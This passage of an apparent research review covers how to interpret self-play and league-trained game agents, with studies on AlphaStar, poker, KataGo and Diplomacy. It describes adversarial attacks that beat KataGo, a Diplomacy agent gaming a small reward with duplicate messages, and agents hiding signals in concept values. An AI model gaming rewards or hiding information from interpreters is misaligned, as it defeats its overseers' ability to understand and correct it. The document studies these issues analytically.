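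Huang and colleagues used human games to train an encoder that turns what their agent has seen of the enemy into a list of numbers representing its belief about the opponent. A second network uses that list to predict what is still hidden, such as how many units of each type the opponent has and which technologies they are researching. They then froze the encoder throughout league training. The agent also earned a reward when scouting improved the predictions. For example, if the probability assigned to the correct answer about one hidden fact rose from 25% to 50%, that fact would contribute log 2, or about 0.69, to the reward.

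A probe on the encoder's output would keep working throughout training because the encoder is frozen, but the rest of the network could still change how it uses that output. The encoder's inferences could also become less accurate, since it learned what a glimpse of a base implies about human opponents, and league opponents may play differently. The complete agent won 35 of 65 games against four professionals, but it was also trained with improved exploiters, so the result doesn't measure the value of the encoder alone.

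Other researchers have extracted readable strategies from behaviour, mostly in small battles. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, used a task in which an agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. It can first capture a Starport, which provides aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down. The method has three steps:

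1. Describe every moment of each game with 51 features written by the researchers, such as whether the agent has aircraft.
2. Group games with similar patterns of features.
3. Search each group for logical formulas that are true far more often than in games played by a random agent.

In one group of games played by a hand-written expert with known rules, the method recovered the rule that once the agent has aircraft, they attack the command centre. That formula was true in every game in the group and almost never true for the random agent. The method was then applied to 1,000 games played by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, which destroyed the command centre in only 13% of them. One group of 158 games showed the same plan of capturing the Starport and then attacking from the air. In the largest group, of 535 games, the agent's units mostly wandered and avoided the enemy.

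The formulas are readable because people wrote the features. The method would give the same result even if the network had no variable for "I have aircraft, so attack". It could still help in a study of persistence. Sequeira and colleagues analysed only one fixed network, but researchers could apply the method to every checkpoint to find when an agent abandoned a plan and when it resumed it, then compare those dates with the scores of old and new probes.

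*BET* (2024) also explains a single trained agent, in a battle between two Stalkers and a stationary defender. The method finds typical situations for each action, and the closer a new situation is to one of them, the more certain the agent is of that action. Small changes to the input could switch the agent from attacking to another action. Work on concept-based policies for cooperative combat is also limited to small battles, and none of these tasks has opponents that learn.

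### Does the knowledge belong to the agent or the league?

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) argues that a league can contain an answer to every strategy even if no single agent has learned more than one. According to the essay, AlphaStar's agents don't reason about what an opponent might do and prepare a reply. When some agents learn a new strategy, agents that don't lose to it replace those that do. The essay's main example is the Zerg agents, which settled on early attacks. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a good Zerg player in a long game, and did worse against human Zerg players than against the other races.

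The criticism best fits the preliminary version of AlphaStar, which was a set of agents drawn from the league's equilibrium mixture. Its two professional opponents faced several of these agents, so a change of strategy between games could have been due to a change of agent. Failing to find a concept of the opponent's strategy in one network would therefore have been little evidence about the whole system.

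The later version of AlphaStar used one network per race, and each main agent had to beat the whole league. Recognising different strategies would help an agent do this, but it could also succeed without recognising any of them, by using a single build that does well against most opponents.

The best reply to the essay came from a reader in the discussion that followed it, who pointed out that the network in DeepMind's Go program plays at a professional level without searching ahead, including in positions that never came up in training. It must have learned more than a list of answers to particular opponents, and the reader saw no difference in principle between strategy in Go and in StarCraft. This is a good argument against the claim that a single network can't contain general strategic knowledge. It doesn't show whether AlphaStar's networks did, and Go players can see the whole board,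 while StarCraft players can't see everything their opponents do.

The games suggest that AlphaStar's agents had some ability to scout and adapt to their opponents, but not much. One commenter claimed that AlphaStar never scouted enemy buildings, but withdrew the claim after two members of the AlphaStar team showed it checking for a Lair, a building that gives Zerg players access to stronger units. The commenter still thought its scouting was much weaker than the rest of its play. A later version beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, even after Serral's late-game army had started to destroy them.

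That defeat could mean that the network failed to recognise the change in Serral's army, or that it recognised the change but had never learned a useful response. A probe for the enemy's army type, trained on other games, could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe detected the change, researchers could alter the network's representation of the army type and see whether the agent built different units.

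## Evidence from poker

In a small enough version of poker, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate exactly what a player should believe about the hidden cards and how that belief should change with the opponent. Nobody can do this for a StarCraft player's beliefs about an army on the unseen side of the map.

### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published the standard example in 1950. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of three (a jack, a queen and a king). The third card stays face down. The first player to act (the opener) either checks, which means passing, or bets one more chip. If the opener bets, the other player (the responder) either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If the opener checks, the responder can check or bet, and the opener must call or fold if the responder bets. If nobody folds, the higher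 card wins. A player wins or loses two chips if a bet is called, and one chip otherwise.

The responder has only one equilibrium strategy:

- With the king, always bet or call.
- With the queen, check after a check, and call a bet one time in three.
- With the jack, bet one time in three after a check, and always fold to a bet.

The opener has one equilibrium strategy for each value of α between 0 and 1/3. The opener bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α. The opener always checks the queen, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. After checking, the opener folds the jack to a bet and calls with the king.

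| α | Bets the jack | Bets the king | Calls with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | 33% |
| 1/6 | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 33% | Always | 67% |

Every strategy in the family loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against the equilibrium responder. An agent could therefore drift from never betting the jack to betting it a third of the time without changing its average result against that opponent. If a probe for bluffing stopped working during training, the cause could be this kind of drift rather than a cycle.

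### Why the jack bets

Against the equilibrium responder, betting the jack earns no more than checking it. Half the time the responder holds the king and calls, so the opener loses two chips. The other half, the responder holds the queen and calls one time in three. The average result of betting is therefore

½ × (−2) + ½ × (⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1) = −1

If the opener checks, a responder with the king bets and the opener folds. A responder with the queen checks and wins with the higher card. The opener loses one chip either way, so checking also earns −1.

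The reason to bluff appears only across many hands. Because the opener bets the king three times as often as the jack, a responder with the queen who faces a bet is facing a bluff one time in four. Calling then earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding. If the opener bluffed less often, the responder should always fold the queen, and the opener's king would never win the extra chip. With more frequent bluffs, the responder should always call with the queen, and every bluff would lose two chips.

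So no feature of a single hand explains why the opener bluffs in that hand. The opener may bet one jack and check the next in the same situation. A typical network outputs a probability of betting, and the program around it then picks an action at random. When α is 1/3, a perfect probe on the network can do no better than predict "no bluff" for every jack, which is right two times in three. A researcher might wrongly take that score as a sign that the network learned the concept poorly. The researcher can instead look for the probability of betting, which the network computes.

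### Is this a bluff?

Now suppose the opener holds the queen, has checked, and faces a bet. The responder always bets with a king and bets with a jack a fraction b of the time. The king and jack were equally likely before the bet, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is b/(1 + b).

| How often the responder bets the jack | Chance of a bluff | Calling earns | Folding earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −2 | −1 |
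| One time in three | 1/4 | −1 | −1 |
| Always | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

The question "is this a bluff?" and the formula for answering it are the same in every row, and only b, which describes the opponent, changes.

Learning can send b round in a loop. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the opener always checks at first, as when α is 0, and calls any bet with the king. The remaining choices affect three deals: queen against jack, queen against king, and king against jack, with the opener's card named first. These are the responder's total winnings over the three:

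| | Opener calls with the queen | Opener folds the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Responder bluffs with the jack | −2 | 0 |
| Responder never bluffs | 0 | −1 |

If the opener calls, the responder should stop bluffing. The opener should then start folding, which makes bluffing profitable again. Once the responder bluffs, the opener should go back to calling. These four changes return both players to their original strategies, and the chance that a bet is a bluff goes from 1/2 to 0 and back.

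An agent that remembers earlier hands could follow such changes without changing its weights. *AlphaExploitem* describes an agent that uses a small transformer to read a history of several hands and trains in a league, in both Kuhn and Leduc poker. The agent won significantly more against flawed hand-written opponents and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies. To do this, it must retain something about how its opponent plays. This could be an estimate of b or something cruder, such as how often the opponent has bet, and its winnings don't show which.

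### Concepts supplied by the designers

In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) built probabilities like these directly into a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The program beat professional players in a study of 44,000 hands. It relies on two concepts that people had already defined.

A range is the probability of each hand a player could hold, given the play so far. In Kuhn poker with α at 1/3, the opener's range after a bet is 1/4 jack, no queens and 3/4 king. A counterfactual value is what a player would earn on average after reaching the same point with a particular hand. For a responder facing that bet, the values are −1 with the jack, −1 with the queen and +2 with the king.

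Each time it acts, DeepStack computes a new strategy for the current situation. It searches only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. The network takes the size of the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges as input, and returns a counterfactual value for every hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network for the later part of a hand on 10 million randomly generated situations that they had already solved.

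A person can therefore read all of the network's inputs and outputs. The network can also use the same weights to value a hand against a frequent bluffer and against a rare one, because the difference between them is part of its input. This is an evaluative concept whose value changes with the opponent while its meaning stays the same. But the designers supplied that arrangement, so it is no evidence that training would discover it. Moravčík and colleagues did not probe the seven hidden layers between input and output during or after training.

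DeepStack also shows that strong play doesn't require a model of the individual opponent. Its calculations cover many possible opponent ranges, but it never estimates how often a particular opponent bluffs. From one turn to the next it keeps only its own range and a list of the opponent's counterfactual values, and it updates both without using the opponent's latest action. This works because DeepStack is designed to play a strategy that nobody can exploit, rather than the best reply to one person. A self-play agent that gets close to equilibrium might not need a concept of its opponent's style either.

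### Probes for hidden cards

Kamel and colleagues probed a poker transformer that had to form its own concepts from records of simulated hands. Their two probes for hand rank were right about 80% and 98% of the time. A random guess would be right about 25% of the time, because the probes usually chose among only four ranks. The simulations produced too few straights and flushes to include them.

The correlation for a hand's chance of winning is much weaker, at 0.59, so the probe accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the simulated odds. Those odds also depend largely on the cards, so even a perfect correlation might not show that the network had learned what other players' bets reveal. The probe did best in the earliest layers, close to the input, which is another reason to suspect that it relied on the cards.

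The simulated players followed a script that gave each a random style at the start of a hand, then chose their actions from estimated odds and rules of thumb. The training data therefore included varied play but no players who learned from each other. Kamel and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, but they report probe results only for a finished network, so the results don't track either concept over training.

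*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) probed an agent trained on games of Indian rummy rather than on text about it. Each player holds 13 hidden cards and tries to arrange them into runs and sets. On each turn, a player draws a card, either unseen from the deck or face up from the discard pile, then discards one. The agent first imitated a strong search-based program, then practised against two weaker rule-based programs.

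A linear probe on the agent's activations predicted which cards the opponent held, with these results over 6,000 games:

| Method | AUC | Opponent's cards among the 13 likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The probe's 13 best guesses included about six of the opponent's cards, compared with about five for card counting. Mohan concludes that the network had learned to infer hidden cards from the opponent's draws and discards.

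The comparison unfairly favors the network, though. The card-counting method treats every unseen card as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand. But when a player picks up a card from the discard pile, everyone knows that player has it until they discard it. The agent's input records these pick-ups, so the probe could have an advantage from public information that card counting ignores. A probe on the raw input would show how much of the 3.4-point gain in AUC comes from inference, but Mohan doesn't report one.

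Mohan probed only the trained network, although the training run saved a checkpoint every 200 updates. Probing those checkpoints would show how much the agent's representation of the opponent's hand drifts through training alone, because the practice opponents never changed and, according to Mohan, formed a ranking without cycles.

### Beliefs that barely affect the bet

A network can represent the opponent's cards accurately and still make little use of that information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested this in three language models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability.

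Linear probes on the models' activations were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions in four of five tests, including the one for a poker opponent's card. In the two-action games, the researchers also tried probes on the raw record of play. These were nearly as accurate as the activation probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which is close to simple counting. They were near chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, so the models had done some of the computation for those concepts.

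The models' beliefs became less reliable as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, a model should multiply its odds that the opponent is the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. In poker, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct updates fell to less than half its starting value by the third turn. The models also began to underreact to new evidence. This drift happens within a single game, without any change in the weights, so researchers comparing checkpoints should compare them at the same point in a game.

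To test whether the beliefs affected play, the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opponent holding a stronger card. They checked whether the model's betting became more like its betting when the opponent really held one. For one model, it did so in only about half of the poker trials, as expected by chance. Similar pushes in the two-action games worked about 70% of the time.

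In those simpler games, the researchers also calculated what the models could have earned by acting on the decoded beliefs. The best reply to the decoded belief would have beaten the model's own play in about 95% of games. For the largest model, that reply would have captured 96% of the possible improvement.

It's unclear why the models did so badly with such good information. They may convert beliefs into actions poorly, or something other than the direction the probe found may control the action. Either way, a probe could work at every checkpoint of such an agent and still reveal very little about why it bets.

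An agent can also play well without a belief concept. When the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs, the models' activations contained the least information about which type they faced, yet the larger models chose the best reply more often than in the easier versions of the task. The researchers suggest that the models acted directly on the record of play without first working out the type.

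None of these experiments followed a model as it learned. The researchers used models that were already trained, whose training data presumably included a great deal about poker, and did not train them on the games. The gap between belief and action also seems to depend on the model. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

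### Two definitions of a bluff

To probe for bluffing, researchers need to label some bets as bluffs, and the obvious definitions can disagree. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* used two definitions in a version of Leduc poker with a full deck, where each player has one private card and both share a public card. One agent was a deep Q-network. The other used counterfactual regret minimisation, which makes an action more likely if it would have done better in the past, and played its average strategy instead of its current one. The agents trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

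Under the simpler definition, a bluff is a raise with an unpaired card below a ten. Under the other, a raise is a bluff if it meets two conditions. The hand must be weaker than the hands with which the player usually makes that raise, and raising must earn more than checking or calling. A bluff succeeds if the opponent folds. The success rates were:

| Definition | Regret-minimising agent | Deep Q-network |
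|---|---|---|
| Weak card | 36% | 34% |
| Weaker than usual for that raise | 37% | 39% |

The paper reports that the deep Q-network bluffed more successfully than the regret-minimising agent, but this is true under only one of the two definitions of a bluff, and the difference is two percentage points. It is clearer that the regret-minimising agent bluffed more often, since it did so under both definitions.

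Kuhn poker shows how far the definitions can diverge. If a player bets only with the jack, every bet is a bluff by the weak-card definition. By the other definition none of them is, because the jack is exactly the hand that the bet suggests. The second condition causes a further problem. At equilibrium, betting the jack earns exactly as much as checking it, so the definition would exclude the standard textbook example of a bluff. (The researchers' program only approximates the definition, so it may count some of these bets.)

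The choice of definition affects any study of persistence. The weak-card definition gives the same card and action the same label at every checkpoint, but under the other definition the label can change whenever the agent's betting habits do, so researchers would have to relabel the bets each time.

The researchers recorded win rates throughout training but counted bluffs only in the finished agents. The deep Q-network won more than 55% of games at its early peak, then fell to between 46% and 49% as its opponent, the regret-minimising agent, adapted. This single reversal could be part of a cycle, or the regret-minimising agent may have learned more slowly and ended up better.

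### Beliefs and reasoning tracked through self-play

*EpiAgent* (2026) does track a belief during training, using a language model that writes its belief down. In its version of Kuhn poker, a game lasts five rounds and each player has one of four secret personas that encourage different betting styles. Before acting, the model guesses its opponent's persona, and it can see that guess when it chooses an action. Training alternates between rewarding guesses that make the opponent's next move easier to predict and rewarding good play, switching every ten updates. It never reveals the opponent's actual persona to the model.

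The researchers tested the guesses against a fixed opponent at steps 0, 60 and 120, and accuracy rose each time. They also replaced the trained model's guesses to see whether its play depended on them:

| Persona given to the model | Average reward, first seat | Average reward, second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The correct persona | 0.232 | 0.195 |

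The model's own guesses closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between random personas and perfect information. This is good evidence that the finished model uses the belief. The researchers did not replace the guesses at earlier checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't test causal persistence.

The belief was also readable from the start, because the designers chose the personas and the model had to state its guess in words. A persona's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. In self-play the model plays both sides, so an "aggressive" opponent may bet quite differently at step 120 than at step 0. Testing against a fixed opponent removes this problem but also removes the changing opponents that could cause drift. *EpiAgent* doesn't report whether the model's strategy cycled.

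In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tracked ways of reasoning instead of beliefs. They trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a trading game. They then used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in the written reasoning from 290 Kuhn poker games, taken from training steps 0, 128 and 400. Three patterns became more common. Late in training, the models calculated expected values in 78% of the samples, went through the possible cases one at a time in 72%, and looked for regularities, such as an opponent who kept betting, in 35%.

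Calculating an expected value works against any opponent, because only the probabilities have to change. The argument for persistence would predict that models use this method more during self-play, as they did. But the models had presumably met expected values in ordinary text before they played, so self-play may only have taught them to use the method more often. The researchers also concentrated on games that the model won, and 290 games across three checkpoints is a small sample.

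It is also unclear how much the opponents' strategies changed. Liu and colleagues report that the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. A slow cycle could produce results this close. But against a fixed outside model, its win rate at Kuhn poker rose from 6% at the start to 69% at step 256, and was 63% at the end. The published percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the final drop may be a difference of one game. The overall rise suggests improvement more than cycling.

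One comparison shows how easily written concepts can disappear. The responder in Kuhn poker has a small built-in advantage, so part of each reward reflects the player's seat rather than the quality of play. The full method corrects for this by subtracting the average reward for each role. Without the correction, the models stopped explaining their moves within about 200 steps and wrote little more than the move itself. After that, someone who relied on the written reasoning could not have detected any of the concepts, even if the activations still contained them.

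## How to interpret an agent whose opponents keep changing

A probe or an intervention on one checkpoint shows what that network represents or uses on the positions in the test. The next checkpoint may differ, and so may the same checkpoint against someone else. Anyone who publishes such a finding should therefore state:

- which checkpoint they studied
- which opponents the agent trained against, and which ones produced the test positions
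- what kind of concept it is
- whether they only decoded the concept or also changed it and watched the agent's behaviour

Labels for beliefs, strategies and the value of moves are incomplete unless they specify the opponent, but a label for a state concept, such as "I hold a pair", can leave the opponent out.

A full interpretation might be "At checkpoint 40, in games against the last ten saved opponents, a probe decodes whether the opponent has skipped its defences, and raising that variable makes the agent more likely to attack early." This is clumsier than "the agent knows when to attack early", but another researcher could test it at checkpoint 60.

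### When an early attack is good

Suppose an early attack in a strategy game wins 80% of games against greedy opponents, who spend everything on their economy, and 30% against cautious ones, who build defences first. A slower plan wins 50% against either kind.

| Greedy share of opponents | Early attack wins | Slower plan wins | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 50% | Early attack |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | Equal |
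| 20% | 40% | 50% | Slower plan |

A researcher who studies the agent when 70% of its opponents are greedy might find a variable that rises before early attacks and label it "early attack is good". The opponents then learn from the attacks to build defences, and the greedy share falls to 20%. The label is now false, although "early attack is good against greedy opponents" is still true.

The longer label is accurate only if the network makes that distinction. It may instead have learned the average value of attacking across all its opponents. To find out, the researcher can take one position and change only what the agent has seen of the opponent's base. The longer label fits if the variable falls when defences appear. If the variable stays the same, a more accurate label is "early attack is good against the opponents of checkpoint 40".

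### Populations and randomised play

Sometimes the agent is a whole population of networks. Suppose population training produces one network that plays rock, one that plays paper and one that plays scissors, and the system picks one at random for each game. The system plays the equilibrium, but a probe on any single network would not find the one-third mix, because the probabilities are stored outside all three. Researchers should interpret the population when the system draws its players from it, and the single network when only one plays, in which case past opponents and exploiters are part of that network's training history.

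A single network can also randomise its actions. One bluff reveals little about its strategy when bluffing and checking earn the same, so researchers should read the network's betting probabilities for every hand it could hold in that situation. If they can see only its actions, they need to observe many. Over 100 hands, the standard error of a one-in-three bluffing rate is about five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish that rate reliably from one in four.

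### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Even a concept fixed by the rules may need to mention an opponent, as safety in Go suggests. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured. A group is safe if the opponent can't capture it against the best defence, and this doesn't depend on who is playing.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an agent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network, but could not see its weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by luring KataGo into passing and ending the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. With a simple restriction on passing, KataGo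 won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected version. This attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then slowly encloses the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

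The attacker is poor at ordinary Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Amateurs, KataGo and the attacker therefore form a cycle. (People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on the team used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.)

The weakness also varied between checkpoints. As the attacker learned to beat later versions of KataGo, it began to win less often against a much earlier one. The team's expert thought this was because the early version played more defensive moves when it was ahead, which often happened to save the group, and not because it was better at recognizing the trap. A checkpoint can therefore resist an attack without having a better concept of safety.

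### What "this group is safe" meant

In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests how the network might misjudge ring-shaped groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer information mostly moves between neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the total can go all the way round and count the same liberties again, so a group with four liberties might appear to have eight. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. Large rings probably matter in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

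Wu also found that the misjudgement disappears if someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner group is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken.

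This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but it covers only a few positions. The researchers did not test whether altering the channels would change KataGo's judgement, and they say the error may begin in an earlier layer.

Whatever the network was calculating, its concept of safety agreed with the human one on ordinary positions and failed on many rings. If rings made up 0.1% of a test set, a probe could match human labels 99.9% of the time and be wrong about every ring. A more accurate label for the concept would be "safe, in the kinds of position that self-play produces". Even when the rules define a concept, its description needs to name the opponents the network trained against, because they determine which positions it learned from.

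### Defences that did not generalise

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers found new ways to beat it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences. Each row below shows a program and an attacker trained against it or an earlier version of it.

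| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. A new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

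In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program, with a modest amount of search, usually beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games against them. It did not drift as a commenter in *Go has been un-solved* had imagined, learning to avoid rings in one corner, then forgetting that defence as it learned to protect another, and so on for ever. But new attackers could still beat it with slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle. The program had accumulated answers to particular attacks without learning the general concept, so stable play is not enough to show that a human-legible concept has formed.

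The transformer result is evidence that convolution isn't the whole explanation, because a transformer can pass information directly between distant points. It is still consistent with Wu's other point, that self-play produces too few rings to learn from.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no ring. KataGo gives away two stones because it expects to recapture, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal. The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, but Wu reports in *Beyond the Board* that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. A probe could probably decode which move is illegal, but that wouldn't explain why KataGo gives the stones away.

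### Reading what agents write in Diplomacy

When the agent is a language model, researchers can look for concepts in its messages and written reasoning. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) does this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territory. Two allies in Diplomacy can both gain at a third player's expense, so the results can't show what cycles in two-player zero-sum games do to concepts.

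The researchers trained a large language model to play over 25 batches of games. They then fed the transcripts to a different model and used a ready-made sparse autoencoder to tag the text with features. They looked for features that became more or less active during training, and had a language model group similar ones. The autoencoder doesn't become outdated as the agent changes, because the model that processes the transcripts stays fixed. But the features describe the agent's writing, so the agent's activations could change without affecting them.

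Late in training, the agent more often corrected itself mid-thought, asked questions to gather intelligence, and adopted the persona of Napoleon, with royal titles. It also sent duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward, and began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A separate method used language models to summarise whole games and produced broader hypotheses, such as that hostility to Germany was growing.

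The researchers tested the hypotheses by asking three developers of the training environment to rate how helpful each one seemed. They then asked a language model, and later human volunteers, to tell early excerpts from late ones with and without each hypothesis.

| Source of hypothesis | Average helpfulness rating | Significantly helped a language model | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
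| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summaries of games | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in both practical tests. An explanation can evidently sound useful without helping anyone predict behaviour. Among the volunteers, the effect of a hypothesis ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28.

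The score of 26 out of 29 is probably too high. The researchers took the excerpt meant to match the hypothesis from passages where the feature was active. If the hypothesis was that royal titles become more common, the language model could pick the excerpt with royal titles as the later one.

They also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper gives a p-value of 0.006, but its reported averages, spreads and ten games per condition imply a p-value of about 0.06, so this result is only suggestive.

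The study also does not compare different sets of opponents. The imperial persona may have worked well against these opponents, or it may have been a harmless habit. Researchers would need to show which opponents it helps against before calling it a strategy.

### Building the concepts in

Designers can also choose the concepts before training. In a concept bottleneck, a network first predicts a value for each concept, then uses those values to choose its action. An experimenter can overwrite one value and see what the agent does.

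In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) built such agents for a game of tag in which one team of robots defends a goal. The concepts included which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker was within range, and whether the attackers were sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random. When the researchers moved the agents from simulation to real robots, correcting mistaken concept values reduced the agents' errors.

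A strategy concept in this design should keep its meaning, because training penalises the network whenever its prediction differs from the human label. A stable meaning is useful to anyone interpreting the network, but it isn't evidence that the concept would form or persist without the labels. The attackers also never learned, and chose among the same three strategies throughout.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, used a concept bottleneck to investigate why rewards oscillated in a capture-the-flag game. At episode 55, the red team discovered a dominant strategy. Grupen overwrote the red agents' concepts and found that the two agents had different roles. One did worse only when Grupen changed its concepts for the attacking blue agent and its own flag, so it was defending. The other depended on its concepts for both opponents and both flags, and was attacking.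 These interventions show which opponents matter to each agent, and repeating them before and after episode 55 would show whether the concepts kept their effects as the strategy changed.

More recent methods extract concepts from the agent itself. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted the activations of agents for 7×7 Go into 64 clusters, then trained policies that received only the number of the current cluster. Changing the number changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Some effect was almost guaranteed, since the policy had no other information about the board. Another test was more informative. Replacing one cluster's moves with random ones cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, while doing the same to the most common cluster lowered it by only 9.4 percentage points.

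However, the clusters changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the clustering with a different random seed. One agent's activations all fell into a single cluster during play, so its policy couldn't distinguish positions, yet it beat the same fixed opponent in 98% of games. A high win rate against one opponent is therefore weak evidence that an agent has any strategic concepts.

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained teams to form their own concepts in small StarCraft battles. On a difficult map, teams with room for only 8 concepts did much worse than teams with 24. After training, the researchers assigned each concept a meaning by measuring which part of an agent's observations the concept affected most when the network reconstructed them. In one battle, a concept linked to a particular enemy unit suddenly became more active as the team began a counter-attack.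 But the procedure assigns a concept to every type of observation, even if the link is weak, and the enemies in these battles don't learn.

### What a fixed vocabulary can miss

A list of concepts works only as long as it covers what opponents do. If the attackers in the tag game started coming up the middle, the network could still represent their strategy only as some combination of left, right and random. Training in a cyclic game could repeatedly produce strategies that the list doesn't cover.

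Zabounidis and colleagues allow for missing concepts by adding an extra channel that carries other information to the part of the network that chooses actions. Because the agent might then rely on the channel and ignore the concepts, they reduce the correlation between the two. But uncorrelated numbers can still share information. For example, if an enemy's position is −1 for left, 0 for centre or 1 for right, each equally likely, then a number that is 1 on either side and 0 in the centre has no correlation with the position, although the position completely determines it. Concept values can carry hidden information too. An agent might output 0.90 or 0.91 for "in range" and use the difference to signal something else.

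These problems are serious, but researchers can test for them. They can round the concept values, and if the agent then plays worse, that suggests it was using the extra decimals. They can also block the extra channel at every checkpoint. If blocking it hurts the agent's play much more after a new kind of opponent appears, the vocabulary probably lacks a concept for that opponent. Researchers could use methods like that of Sun and colleagues to find candidate concepts, but people would still have to name them and test them in games against the new opponent.
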